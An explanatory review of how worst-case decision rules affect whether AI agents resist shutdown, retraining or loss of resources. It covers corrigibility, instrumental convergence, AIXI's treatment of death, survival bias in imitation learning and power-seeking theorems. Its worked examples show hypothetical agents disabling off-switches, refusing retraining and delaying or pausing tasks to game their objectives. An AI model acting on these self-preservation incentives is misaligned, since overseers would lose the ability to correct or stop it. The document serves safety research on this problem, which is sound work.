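# Worst-case decision rules that treat shutdown and modification as ruin

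## Worst-case rules, ruin and the argument about shutdown

A worst-case decision rule is a way of choosing under uncertainty that gives bad outcomes, or pessimistic probabilities, more weight than expected utility does. Portfolio managers use such rules to limit the size of rare losses, and some researchers now want to build them into artificial agents, meaning software that pursues goals with little supervision. A long-standing problem in AI safety is that people need to be able to switch an agent off or retrain it, but a capable agent may act to stop them. A worst-case rule could strengthen that resistance if the agent's objective puts shutdown among the worst outcomes, or weaken it if the worst outcome the agent foresees is damage it would do by continuing to run.

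### Five rules and one gamble

The other rules depart from expected utility, which is the standard. The agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) write this as EU(A) = Σ u(A|Sᵢ) p(Sᵢ), where A is an action and the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world. They compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with another that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, and only this average counts, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them, although hardly any person would be.

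Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald defended the same rule, which is called minimax when stated for losses. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes Wald calling it reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

Gilboa and Schmeidler's own rule, published in 1989, is less drastic. The agent holds a set C of probability distributions instead of one, works out each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. This rule is called maxmin expected utility, and it is motivated by a puzzle about two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People offered $100 for naming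 the colour of a drawn ball tend not to care which colour they bet on, yet they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability for the second urn fits both preferences, but a set of probabilities does. If the share of red might be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of $40, against $50 for the known urn. This preference for known probabilities over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion.

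Designers of learning agents have adopted the idea. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that values each policy at its lowest expected value across a set of admissible evaluators. The paper calls this maximin, but the minimum is over expectations rather than single outcomes, so the rule is related to Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

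Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, needs only one distribution. It is the average result over the worst fraction alpha of cases. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, use alpha for the confidence level on losses, so their alpha of 80% corresponds to an alpha of 20% here. They also stress that when the cut-off falls in the middle of an outcome's probability, only part of that outcome enters the average, which matters in small examples.

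Unlike an agent that follows one of the other rules, an agent with concave utility still maximises expected utility. It is cautious because each extra unit of money or output adds less utility than the one before. This makes it risk-averse, meaning that when it knows the probabilities, it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AIs to have concave utility, gives the example of an agent that takes $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

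Suppose an agent runs a machine with two settings. The steady setting always yields 60 units. The fast setting has a 90% chance of yielding 100 units and a 10% chance of jamming and yielding nothing. Utility equals output, except for the concave agent, whose utility is the square root of output. The maxmin agent knows only that the chance of a jam is between 5% and 30%.

| Rule | Value of the fast setting | Equivalent sure output | Choice |
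|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.9 × 100 | 90 | Fast |
| Concave utility | 0.9 × √100 = 9 | 81 | Fast |
| Maxmin expected utility | 0.7 × 100 | 70 | Fast |
| CVaR, worst 20% | half jams, half full output | 50 | Steady |
| Maximin | a jam | 0 | Steady |

Some of these choices depend on a setting inside the rule. The CVaR agent switches to fast once alpha exceeds 25%, and the maxmin agent switches to steady once the highest chance of a jam in its set exceeds 40%. CVaR over all cases is the plain average, and over a small enough fraction it is the worst outcome. Maxmin expected utility is the same as expected utility when its set contains one distribution, and the same as maximin when its set contains every distribution. "Worst-case agent" can therefore mean anything from a mildly pessimistic agent to one that ignores the odds entirely, so a claim that holds for maximin may fail for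 the other rules.

### Ruin, shutdown, modification and loss of resources

Ruin is an outcome that the agent cannot leave and that scores at or near the bottom of its objective. Shutdown stops the agent permanently, unlike an interruption, which is temporary. Modification changes the agent's goals or behaviour, for example by retraining, so its successor may pursue something else. Loss of resources leaves the agent running with the same goals but less means to pursue them, such as fewer processors or an empty account.

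None of the last three is ruin by definition. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, models pressing the shutdown button as a move to a state in which the agent has no further choices. The agent therefore cannot escape that state, which is one half of ruin. The model doesn't settle how the agent scores the state, and Thornley allows for agents that prefer the button pressed. An agent that has already finished its only task, such as a calculation, may lose nothing when it is shut down.

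The ranking of shutdown and modification can also reverse. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that software able to copy itself need not care about any particular running copy, and treats preserving goals as in a sense more fundamental than survival. For such an agent, the shutdown of one copy is a small loss, while retraining every copy could be ruin. Modification can even be worse than a complete stop, because a stopped agent no longer advances the old goal but a retrained one may use the same resources to work against it. Arguments that group shutdown and modification together therefore need to establish a low score for each.

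### Corrigibility and the ordinary case for survival

The standard term for an agent that accepts correction comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent:

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage;
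4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or rewrites itself.

Thornley studies a narrower shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent could meet all three conditions and still resist retraining.

Worries about shutdown arose long before anyone tied them to worst-case rules. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their utility functions against modification and acquire resources. By a "drive" Omohundro meant a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) condenses the argument using the example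 of a chess program. If the program's goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing no chess, then it should try to avoid being turned off. Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one such aim, because an agent that still exists later can usually do more for its goal then. The argument doesn't require the agent to fear death or value survival for its own sake.

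The argument does assume something about the agent's other goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that survival may serve one goal and conflict with others, such as respect for human preferences, so we can't infer what the agent will choose without knowing all its goals and how much weight each has. The inference is even weaker where continuing would lead to catastrophe, since a catastrophe would itself frustrate many goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis on agents with randomly selected desires and finds that they tend to preserve those desires, as Bostrom conjectured, and to make choices that leave less to chance.

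### The argument under examination

Adding a worst-case rule to this picture produces a stronger claim:

1. The agent ranks its options by their worst outcomes.
2. Shutdown or modification is the worst outcome it considers.
3. It can act to make that outcome less likely or less bad.
4. So it will give up more to resist than an expected-utility maximiser would.

The machine with two settings can also represent a choice about shutdown. The fast setting now means leaving the off-switch alone: the agent produces 100 units unless its overseers shut it down, which happens with probability 10% and scores zero. The steady setting means giving up 40 units to disable the switch. Each rule makes the same choice as in the table, so the expected-utility maximiser leaves the switch alone and the maximin agent disables it. The most output each agent would give up to remove the risk entirely is 100 minus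 its equivalent sure output, which is 10 units for expected utility, 19 for the square-root scale, 30 for maxmin expected utility and 50 for CVaR. The maximin agent would give up any amount short of 100.

Soares and colleagues derived the expected-utility part of this in general form. Suppose an action costs χ and raises by δ the chance that the button stays unpressed. The agent prefers that action when

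δ × (v − c) > p × χ,

where v is what the agent achieves after paying if no press comes, c is the score of shutdown, and p is the chance of no press if it leaves the button alone. With the figures above, 0.1 × (100 − χ) exceeds 0.9 × χ for any cost below 10. The formula also shows how much premise 2 does without any help from premise 1. Lower c far enough and an ordinary expected-utility maximiser will pay as much as one likes, so a strongly resistant agent is not in itself evidence of a worst-case rule.

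Premise 3 is too loose for strict maximin, because the conclusion follows only if an action rules shutdown out or makes it less bad. If disabling the switch only cut the chance of shutdown from 10% to 5%, the worst outcome would still be shutdown, with the same score of zero. A strict maximin agent would have no reason to give up anything for that reduction, while the expected-utility maximiser would still give up about 5 units. Under CVaR or maxmin expected utility, a reduction that leaves some chance of shutdown can still give the agent a reason to disable the switch.

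### The rival argument

A different second premise turns the conclusion round:

1. The agent ranks its options by their worst outcomes.
2. The worst outcomes it considers are harms that it causes.
3. Stopping, or leaving the decision to a human who can switch it off, makes those harms less likely or less bad.
4. So it will stop or defer, and more readily than an expected-utility maximiser would.

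Suppose that finishing a task scores 100, stopping scores zero, and continuing has a 1% chance of causing an accident that scores −1,000. An agent that maximises expected utility continues, because continuing has an expected utility of 89. A maximin agent stops, and so does an agent that maximises CVaR over the worst 5% of cases, which average −120. If the agent uses the worst 20% of cases instead, they average 45 and it continues.

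Thorstad adds that such an agent should treat a request to stop as evidence that continuing is dangerous, because people seldom ask for a shutdown without cause. The agent should therefore raise its probability of rare catastrophes. If the request raises the chance of the accident from 1% to 10%, the expected utility of continuing falls to −10 and even the expected-utility maximiser stops. Work on off-switches uses the same kind of inference. The maximin agent had stopped before anyone asked, which is safe but means it never does the job.

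The argument depends on the agent's objective giving harm to people a very low score. Thorstad concedes that someone could resist the argument by supposing that agents are badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, but holds that this supposition needs its own defence. Likewise, a designer who expects caution to produce deference has to show that the objective ranks harm to people, rather than the agent's own shutdown, as the worst outcome. If the objective scores both very low, whether the agent defers depends on which it ranks lower and how likely each is under each available action.

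The two arguments share their first premise and can fail at different steps, which the later sections take up as follows.

| Step | Where it faces a test |
|---|---|
| Premise 1, the worst-case rule | How risk-sensitive learning magnifies the threat of interruption; Why ambiguity-averse agents may want to lock in choices |
| Premise 2, shutdown as the worst outcome | How an objective gives shutdown a value; Designs that change how an agent ranks shutdown |
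| Premise 3, effective resistance | Preventing shutdown versus preparing for it; When resistance is itself the gamble |
| Rival premise 2, harm as the worst outcome | When stopping is the cautious choice |
| Rival premise 3, stopping or deferring as protection | Deferring to humans when their wishes are uncertain |
| The conclusions, against observed behaviour | Company managers who resist removal; What tests of language models show |

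## How an objective gives shutdown a value

The score an agent gives to being shut down depends on its objective and on how its model of the world represents shutdown. Designers can set this score without meaning to. Under Premise 2 of the argument, shutdown has the lowest score on the agent's scale.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found an accidental score of this kind in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI acts in cycles. It takes an action, receives a percept (an observation and a reward), and then takes the next action. It predicts percepts with a weighted mixture of programs, some of which stop producing output partway through, and no algorithm can identify all of those in advance. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next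 percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. The technical name for such an incomplete distribution is a semimeasure. After a history h and an action a, the missing probability is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where ν is the model of the environment and the sum runs over every possible next percept e.

Martin and colleagues interpret L as the probability that the agent dies at that step. In this framework, an agent is a rule that maps a history ending in a percept to an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent can never act again.

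A more familiar way to model death is as an absorbing state, where the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. Their Theorem 5 shows that the two models give every policy the same value if the reward in the absorbing state is 0. A policy's value is a sum over time steps, and the steps after death each add zero to it in the absorbing-state model and are left out of it in the other. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although its design includes no explicit notion of death.

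Whether zero is a good score depends on the other rewards. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step and discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9. Continuing for ever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, and death is worth 0. Now subtract 1 from every reward. Continuing is worth −5 and death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. Martin and colleagues prove both halves of this for an agent that knows its environment:

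- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above zero (Theorem 7).
- If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

If histories never end, adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it adds the same amount, c / (1 − γ), to every total, where γ is the discount factor. A history that ends after T steps misses the later part of that sum, which is γᵀ × c / (1 − γ). A negative constant therefore acts as a bonus for ending early, and a positive one as a penalty.

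An explicit death state removes the effect if its reward shifts with the others. In the example, its reward falls from 0 to −1 per step, so death is now worth −10. Continuing is worth −5, so the agent still gains 5 by staying alive. However, the designer now has to choose a score for death, because the mathematics no longer determines one.

A low score for death doesn't guarantee a lasting motive to avoid it either. AIXI learns about its environment only from histories in which it survived. Each time it survives a risky step, it shifts its belief towards a version of the environment without that risk. Martin and colleagues show that its estimate of the chance of death on the path it is taking goes to zero in the long run, even if the true chance does not. As this estimate shrinks, an agent that maximises expected reward will give up less and less to avoid death. Strict maximin would not adjust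 until the estimate reached exactly zero. Estimates for untried actions can stay high, so an agent that has never jumped off a cliff may go on expecting the fall to kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. A program that stops predicting may just be a poor predictor. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, meaning that something will happen next but the model does not specify what. The incomplete distribution then represents a set of complete distributions, each of which allocates the missing probability differently.

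One way to value a policy is to use the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to probabilities that do not add up to one. For models of this kind, it equals the lowest expected value over the whole set of probability distributions, so maximising it is a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule. The agent assigns all the missing probability to the worst continuation its reward scale allows.

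Their Theorem 11 shows that this pessimistic reading and the death reading give every policy the same value if the possible rewards are finite in number, include 0, and are never negative. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 at every later step, the same as after death. Under those conditions, pessimism about gaps in its model can lead an agent with no concept of death to avoid endings just as AIXI does.

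If the lowest possible reward is above 0, the two readings can lead to opposite actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ.

| Policy | Value if missing probability is death | Value if it is ignorance, read pessimistically |
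|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1 | 1 |
| Always the second action | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Wyeth and Hutter give the two death values and note that the Choquet value of the second policy is higher. That value is 4/3 because no reward on this scale is below 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step. An agent that treats the gaps as death takes the safe action, while the pessimistic agent takes the dangerous one.

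The two readings also differ when rewards are negative, but in the opposite direction. Suppose the possible rewards in the earlier example were 0, 0.5 and 1, and the designer subtracts 1 from each. On the death reading, an ending is worth 0 and continuing is worth −5, so the agent seeks the ending. On the pessimistic reading, the agent assigns the missing probability to a reward of −1 at every step, which is worth −10, so it prefers to continue. Adding a constant to every reward never changes this agent's choices, because the value of the worst continuation shifts by the same amount as the others.

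This gives premise 2 some support, but only if the agent's model represents shutdown as missing probability. An agent that is pessimistic about missing probability would then value shutdown the same as the worst rewards on its scale. If the model instead contains shutdown as an ordinary state with its own reward, this pessimism does not apply to it. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. Another option is to scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which amounts to ignoring the programs that have stopped predicting. An agent that did this would plan as though the interaction could not end.

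### Accidental scores in trained systems

AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, but practical systems have the same problem with zero reward. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that each step came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when that estimate is higher. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, noticed that common algorithms of this type implicitly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends.

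Let D be the discriminator's estimate for a step. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going. Another, log D, is never positive, so the agent gains by ending the episode quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with three states, the last of which is the goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With the never-negative reward, a well-trained discriminator gives about 0.3 for the first step, 0.477 for the step into the goal, and almost nothing for stepping back from the second state to the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a total reward of about 0.77. Stepping back once and repeating the first step before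 going to the goal raises the total to about 1.06. An agent that does this has learned to delay finishing, although its designers only wanted it to copy an expert who finished at once.

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by also learning a reward for the absorbing state, which follows the end of an episode. They added a marker for that state to the discriminator's input so that the discriminator could estimate whether the expert would have ended the episode. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, this fix can hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. This matters for shutdown because a designer who wants an agent to treat a finished job, an accident and a press of the off-switch differently needs a separate score for each.

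A program from 2013 learns to play Nintendo games from a short recording of a person playing. It finds values in the game's memory that tend to rise as play goes on, then simulates many possible futures and picks the button presses that raise those values most. It was terrible at Tetris and never completed a line, perhaps because placing a piece earns a few points however badly it fits. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed.

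Nobody had told the program that losing was bad. Its author suggests that when it paused similarly in another game, pausing probably looked like modest progress because counters such as the position in the music kept rising. In Super Mario Bros., the same program jumped straight into a pit. Its objective did not include the number of lives, and starting again one screen back set it back only slightly. How it treated "death" therefore depended on what happened afterwards to the numbers in its objective. The program compared futures by adding up their gains and losses, so the permanent pause did not require a worst-case rule.

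### Where shutdown ranks under different objectives

The objectives in the examples so far are running totals, so shutdown matters because nothing is counted after it. Other objectives rank shutdown differently, and they may not give modification or loss of resources a similar rank.

| What the objective scores | Shutdown | Modification | Loss of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of gains | Bottom, because gains stop | Below shutdown only if the successor can cause losses | Above shutdown while some gains continue |
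| Running total of costs | Top, because costs stop | Below shutdown if the successor keeps incurring costs | Below shutdown, especially if each step now costs more |
| A finished task | Failure before completion, no loss afterwards | Bad if the successor abandons or undoes the work | Bad only if completion becomes less likely |
| Harms the agent causes | At or near the top | Bad if the successor is less careful | Little effect, unless it causes accidents |
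| End states | Wherever the designer places it | Depends on the end state the successor brings about | Depends on which end states stay within reach |

In the row on harms, the value of shutdown depends on how the objective is worded. An objective that counts only the harms an agent causes will usually favour stopping, but one that counts every harm the agent could have prevented may rank shutdown among the worst outcomes, for instance if the agent controls a hospital's ventilators. Small details can also change the row on finished tasks. If the task is to make a cup of tea and keep it hot, the agent still has a reason to keep running once the tea is ready.

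### Modification judged by the present goal

Whether modification counts as a loss depends on which goal the agent uses to judge it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways for an agent to value a change to itself.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have then. It gains by switching to a function that gives every situation the top score.
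- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing its actions. It is indifferent to modification because it does not foresee the effects.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and it correctly predicts that its successor will act on the new one.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a command for rewriting its own utility function so that it always returns 1. The hedonistic agent would use the command, but the realistic agent would not, because a successor that values every move equally would win fewer games. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will be optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. Their model only covers changes that the agent makes to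 itself, but they add that the agent would resist if its designers tried to correct a wrongly specified utility function.

Modification cannot rank below shutdown in this model if shutdown scores 0. Every utility lies between 0 and 1, so even a successor that destroys everything the agent had built scores at least 0 per step. The ranking Bostrom had in mind, with modification below shutdown, requires a scale that extends below shutdown's score.

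Take the agent that earns 0.5 per step, and let its scale include losses:

| Outcome | Reward per step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Continues unchanged | 0.5 | 5 |
| Continues with fewer resources | 0.2 | 2 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |
| Successor with an unrelated goal | 0 | 0 |
| Successor that undoes the agent's work | −0.2 | −2 |

If retraining would certainly produce the last of these successors, the agent would rather be shut down, whichever decision rule it uses. When the result of retraining is uncertain, the choice can depend on the rule. Suppose retraining has a 90% chance of producing a successor that is better at the present goal, worth 6, and a 10% chance of producing the one worth −2. The expected value is 5.2, more than the 5 from refusing, so an expected-utility maximiser accepts retraining. A maximin agent refuses because the worst result of retraining, −2, is below 5. It would refuse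 even if the bad result had a chance of one in a million, so an overseer could not change its choice by making retraining more reliable unless the bad result became impossible.

Losing resources is usually less bad for an agent than shutdown or modification, because resources matter only for what they contribute to its goal. Omohundro's chess robot wants money for chess books and tutors, but without it the robot can still play, only less well. The loss becomes ruin only if it leaves the agent permanently unable to advance its goal. Losing one of many copies is also a partial loss, but it may still matter to that copy. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that each copy will usually still try to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the shared goal than of the others'.

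### Does shutdown rank low under most goals?

Someone defending premise 2 could reply that although these rankings differ in detail, most goals still give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) supports part of this reply with a counting argument. In its main example, Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and in the other four the best ending requires Pac-Man to stay alive. Swapping death's utility with that of either fruit turns an assignment that favours death into one that favours survival.

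Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if rearranging its settings redirects its choices from one set of outcomes to another. They prove that, under most of its settings, such a rule favours the set it can be redirected towards, which is typically the larger one. In Pac-Man, staying alive keeps more options open, so they count favouring it as seeking power.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for seven decision rules, including choosing the best option, choosing at random among options above a threshold, and even choosing the worst option. An agent that minimises utility also goes right in four of the six orders, because death is the worst ending in only two.

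That last count is a problem for premise 2. Death is rarely the best ending, so most agents have a reason to avoid it, but it is just as rarely the worst. With ten possible endings, all with different utilities, death is the best in a tenth of the possible rankings and the worst in another tenth. The theorem therefore supports a widespread preference for survival, but it doesn't show that shutdown is ruin for most goals.

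None of the seven rules is a worst-case rule. A further theorem covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, which leaves out maximin, CVaR and maxmin expected utility. This omission matters only when the endings are uncertain. In the Pac-Man example, each option leads to one known ending, so the worst, average and best cases are the same. Suppose instead that going right gives Pac-Man a 90% chance of fruit and a 10% chance of dying to a second ghost. An expected-utility maximiser goes right whenever the fruit scores higher than death. A maximin agent never strictly prefers to go right, because going left leads to death and the worst outcome of going right is no better. The definition of retargetability can apply to worst-case rules, but someone has to check whether it holds for the particular options.

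Counting goals also does not show how likely an agent is to have each one, an objection Thorstad raises against Krakovna and Kramár. In 2023 they built on Turner's work by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. For any such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, the new function no longer favours shutdown, and they assume it is just as likely as the original. If there are many such states, only a small minority of the functions favour shutdown.

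Thorstad replies that training also affects behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it never encountered an albino snake in training. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour them in new situations. This is a good objection to treating the learned goals as equally likely, but how reassuring it is depends on the training. Thorstad accepts that current training may include few shutdown requests and that adding more would be sensible.

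Thorstad's other objection is that survival may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with the rest. Suppose an agent values its output, which is worth 5 if it continues and 0 if it stops. It also values compliance, so ignoring a shutdown request lowers the value of continuing by w, to 5 − w. Survival always serves the output goal, but it serves the agent's goals as a whole only if w is below 5.

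Turner and Tadepalli avoid part of this objection because they assign utilities to whole outcomes, so any trade-off between goals is already included. In their terms, a large w means that outcomes in which the agent ignores a request have low utility. Whether trained agents will have utilities like that is an empirical question that cannot be answered by counting all the possible utilities.

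## How risk-sensitive learning magnifies the threat of interruption

If shutdown scores lowest, as premise 2 requires, a worst-case rule adds more to an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown when shutdown is less likely. In the earlier off-switch example, the agent earns 100 if it finishes its task and 0 if its overseers stop it. An interruption counts as a stop if it lasts until the task is over. If the chance of a stop falls from 10% to 1%, the most that an agent maximising expected return will give up to remove the threat falls from 10 to 1, while a maximin agent will still give up anything less than 100.

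### An adversary inside the calculation

CVaR has a second definition, known as its dual form, which makes the extra payment easy to calculate. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, state it for costs. For returns it becomes

CVaR(X) = min Σ qᵢ xᵢ, where each qᵢ ≤ pᵢ / α and Σ qᵢ = 1.

The xᵢ are the possible returns, the pᵢ are their probabilities, and the qᵢ are altered probabilities. CVaR is what the expected return would be if an adversary chose the qᵢ to make it as low as possible, but could multiply each pᵢ by at most 1/α. CVaR is therefore a special case of maxmin expected utility, in which the set of distributions consists of all those the adversary can produce.

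With α = 5%, the adversary can multiply a probability by up to 20. It raises a 1% chance of interruption to 20%, which lowers the value of the task from 100 to 80, so the agent will give up as much as 20 to remove the threat. If the true chance of interruption is 5%, the adversary can make interruption certain, and the agent will give up as much as 100, as under maximin. Below 5%, the CVaR agent will give up exactly 1/α times as much as an expected-return maximiser.

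Exponential risk, also called entropic risk, charges the adversary for each change instead of setting a limit. In their survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) call it the most widely used measure in risk-sensitive decisions over time. Its usual form and its dual form are

−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)] = min { Σ qᵢ xᵢ + (1/θ) Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) },

where θ sets the degree of caution. The last sum is the relative entropy, which is zero when the altered probabilities equal the true ones and grows as they move apart. A larger θ makes changes cheaper for the adversary.

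With θ = 0.05, the adversary raises the chance of interruption from 1% to about 60%. The expected return falls to about 40, but the penalty for changing the probability adds back about 42, so the agent values the task at about 82 and will give up as much as 18 units of return to remove the threat.

| Chance of interruption | Expected return | Entropic risk, θ = 0.05 | CVaR, worst 5% | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
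| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2 | 100 |
| 1% | 1 | 18 | 20 | 100 |
| 5% | 5 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 20 | 68 | 100 | 100 |

Each entry is the most return the agent would give up to remove the threat. Entropic risk increases this amount most, in relative terms, when the threat is rare. The amount is about 27 times the expected-return figure at a 0.1% chance of interruption, but only about 3 times at 20%. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz explain that entropic risk is close to the mean minus θ/2 times the variance when θ is small. At a 1% chance of interruption, this common approximation gives only 3.5 instead of 18, so it badly understates how strongly the agent reacts to a rare total loss.

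The adversary shifts probability towards the lowest-scoring outcomes, so it makes shutdown more likely only if nothing else scores lower. Suppose the task also has a 5% chance of an accident that scores −50. The accident then makes up all of the worst 5% of cases, so CVaR is −50 with or without the threat of interruption. This agent would give up no return to remove the threat, while an expected-return maximiser would give up 1.

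Neither of these adversaries can turn a probability of zero into a threat, because multiplying zero leaves it at zero and the relative-entropy penalty for raising it is infinite. Neither rule therefore makes an agent count interruption as a loss if it is certain nobody will interrupt it.

### When the threat returns at every step

In longer tasks, the adversary can act many times. Chow and colleagues prove that the CVaR of a total cost equals the worst expected cost when the adversary can alter the probabilities at every step, as long as the product of its multipliers along any path is at most 1/α. If it uses the full multiplier early on a path, it cannot raise that path's probability any further. The multiplier still available changes as events unfold, which is one reason a CVaR agent may later abandon its own plan.

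In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and a single rule governs the transitions. A robust Markov decision process replaces that rule with a set of rules from which an adversary chooses. In the definition that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) use in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, the adversary may choose a different rule at each step, and a policy's value is the lowest expected discounted reward that these choices can produce. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a set of rules within a fixed total variation distance of a nominal one, which limits how much probability the adversary can move at each step.

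The contamination set is simpler. The agent's best estimate P of the next state applies with a share 1 − ρ, and the adversary chooses the rest:

(1 − ρ) P + ρ q, for any distribution q over the states.

*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as letting nature perturb the transition arbitrarily with a small probability. Unlike the adversary in CVaR, this one can introduce a risk of shutdown that the agent's estimate leaves out. If shutdown is the worst state and has a value of zero, the adversary sends its whole share there, and the value of a state s becomes

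V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − ρ) E V(s′) ],

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state under P. The agent therefore plans as if its discount factor were γ(1 − ρ). *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that the optimal policy under a contamination set is the same as in an ordinary process with this lower discount factor, and treats the result as a sign that such sets have limited use.

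With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.05 and a reward of 1 per step, running forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 without the adversary. With the adversary, the discount factor falls to 0.9405 and the value to about 16.8. The agent also becomes short-sighted about long projects. The value of a reward of 100 that arrives after 50 steps falls from about 60 to less than 5, so the agent would rather have 10 immediately.

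The same agent would give up about 83 units of reward for an action that removed the threat entirely. If removing the threat took time instead, the agent would go without any reward for up to 29 steps, but no longer.

In the basic contamination set, the adversary gets the same share ρ after every action, so no action can remove the threat. Disabling an off-switch therefore has no special value, and the worst-case rule only shortens the agent's horizon. The agent gives up 83 to disable the switch only if the designer gives it a model in which ρ falls to zero once the switch is disabled. Zhang and colleagues' definition permits this because the size of the set can vary with the state and action. A designer who wanted to avoid rewarding resistance could therefore keep ρ the same everywhere.

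The figure of 83 also overstates what the worst-case rule adds if the agent already expects interruptions. Suppose its best estimate includes a 1% chance of shutdown at every step. Running is then worth about 50, so an expected-return maximiser would give up about 50 units of return to remove the threat permanently. Adding contamination lowers the value of running to about 14.5 and raises the amount the agent would give up to about 85. In the one-off example, CVaR multiplied that amount by 20. Here the worst-case rule less than doubles it, because a small risk that recurs at every step already halves the value of running for an ordinary agent.

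### Pessimism about runs that end early

Trained agents can behave similarly even when nobody has instructed them to avoid an ending. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying actions itself, and many methods are pessimistic about actions that the recordings do not cover. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained such agents with rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true rewards. On a task where a one-legged robot must hop forward, these agents often outperformed the policy that had produced the recordings and stayed upright for longer.

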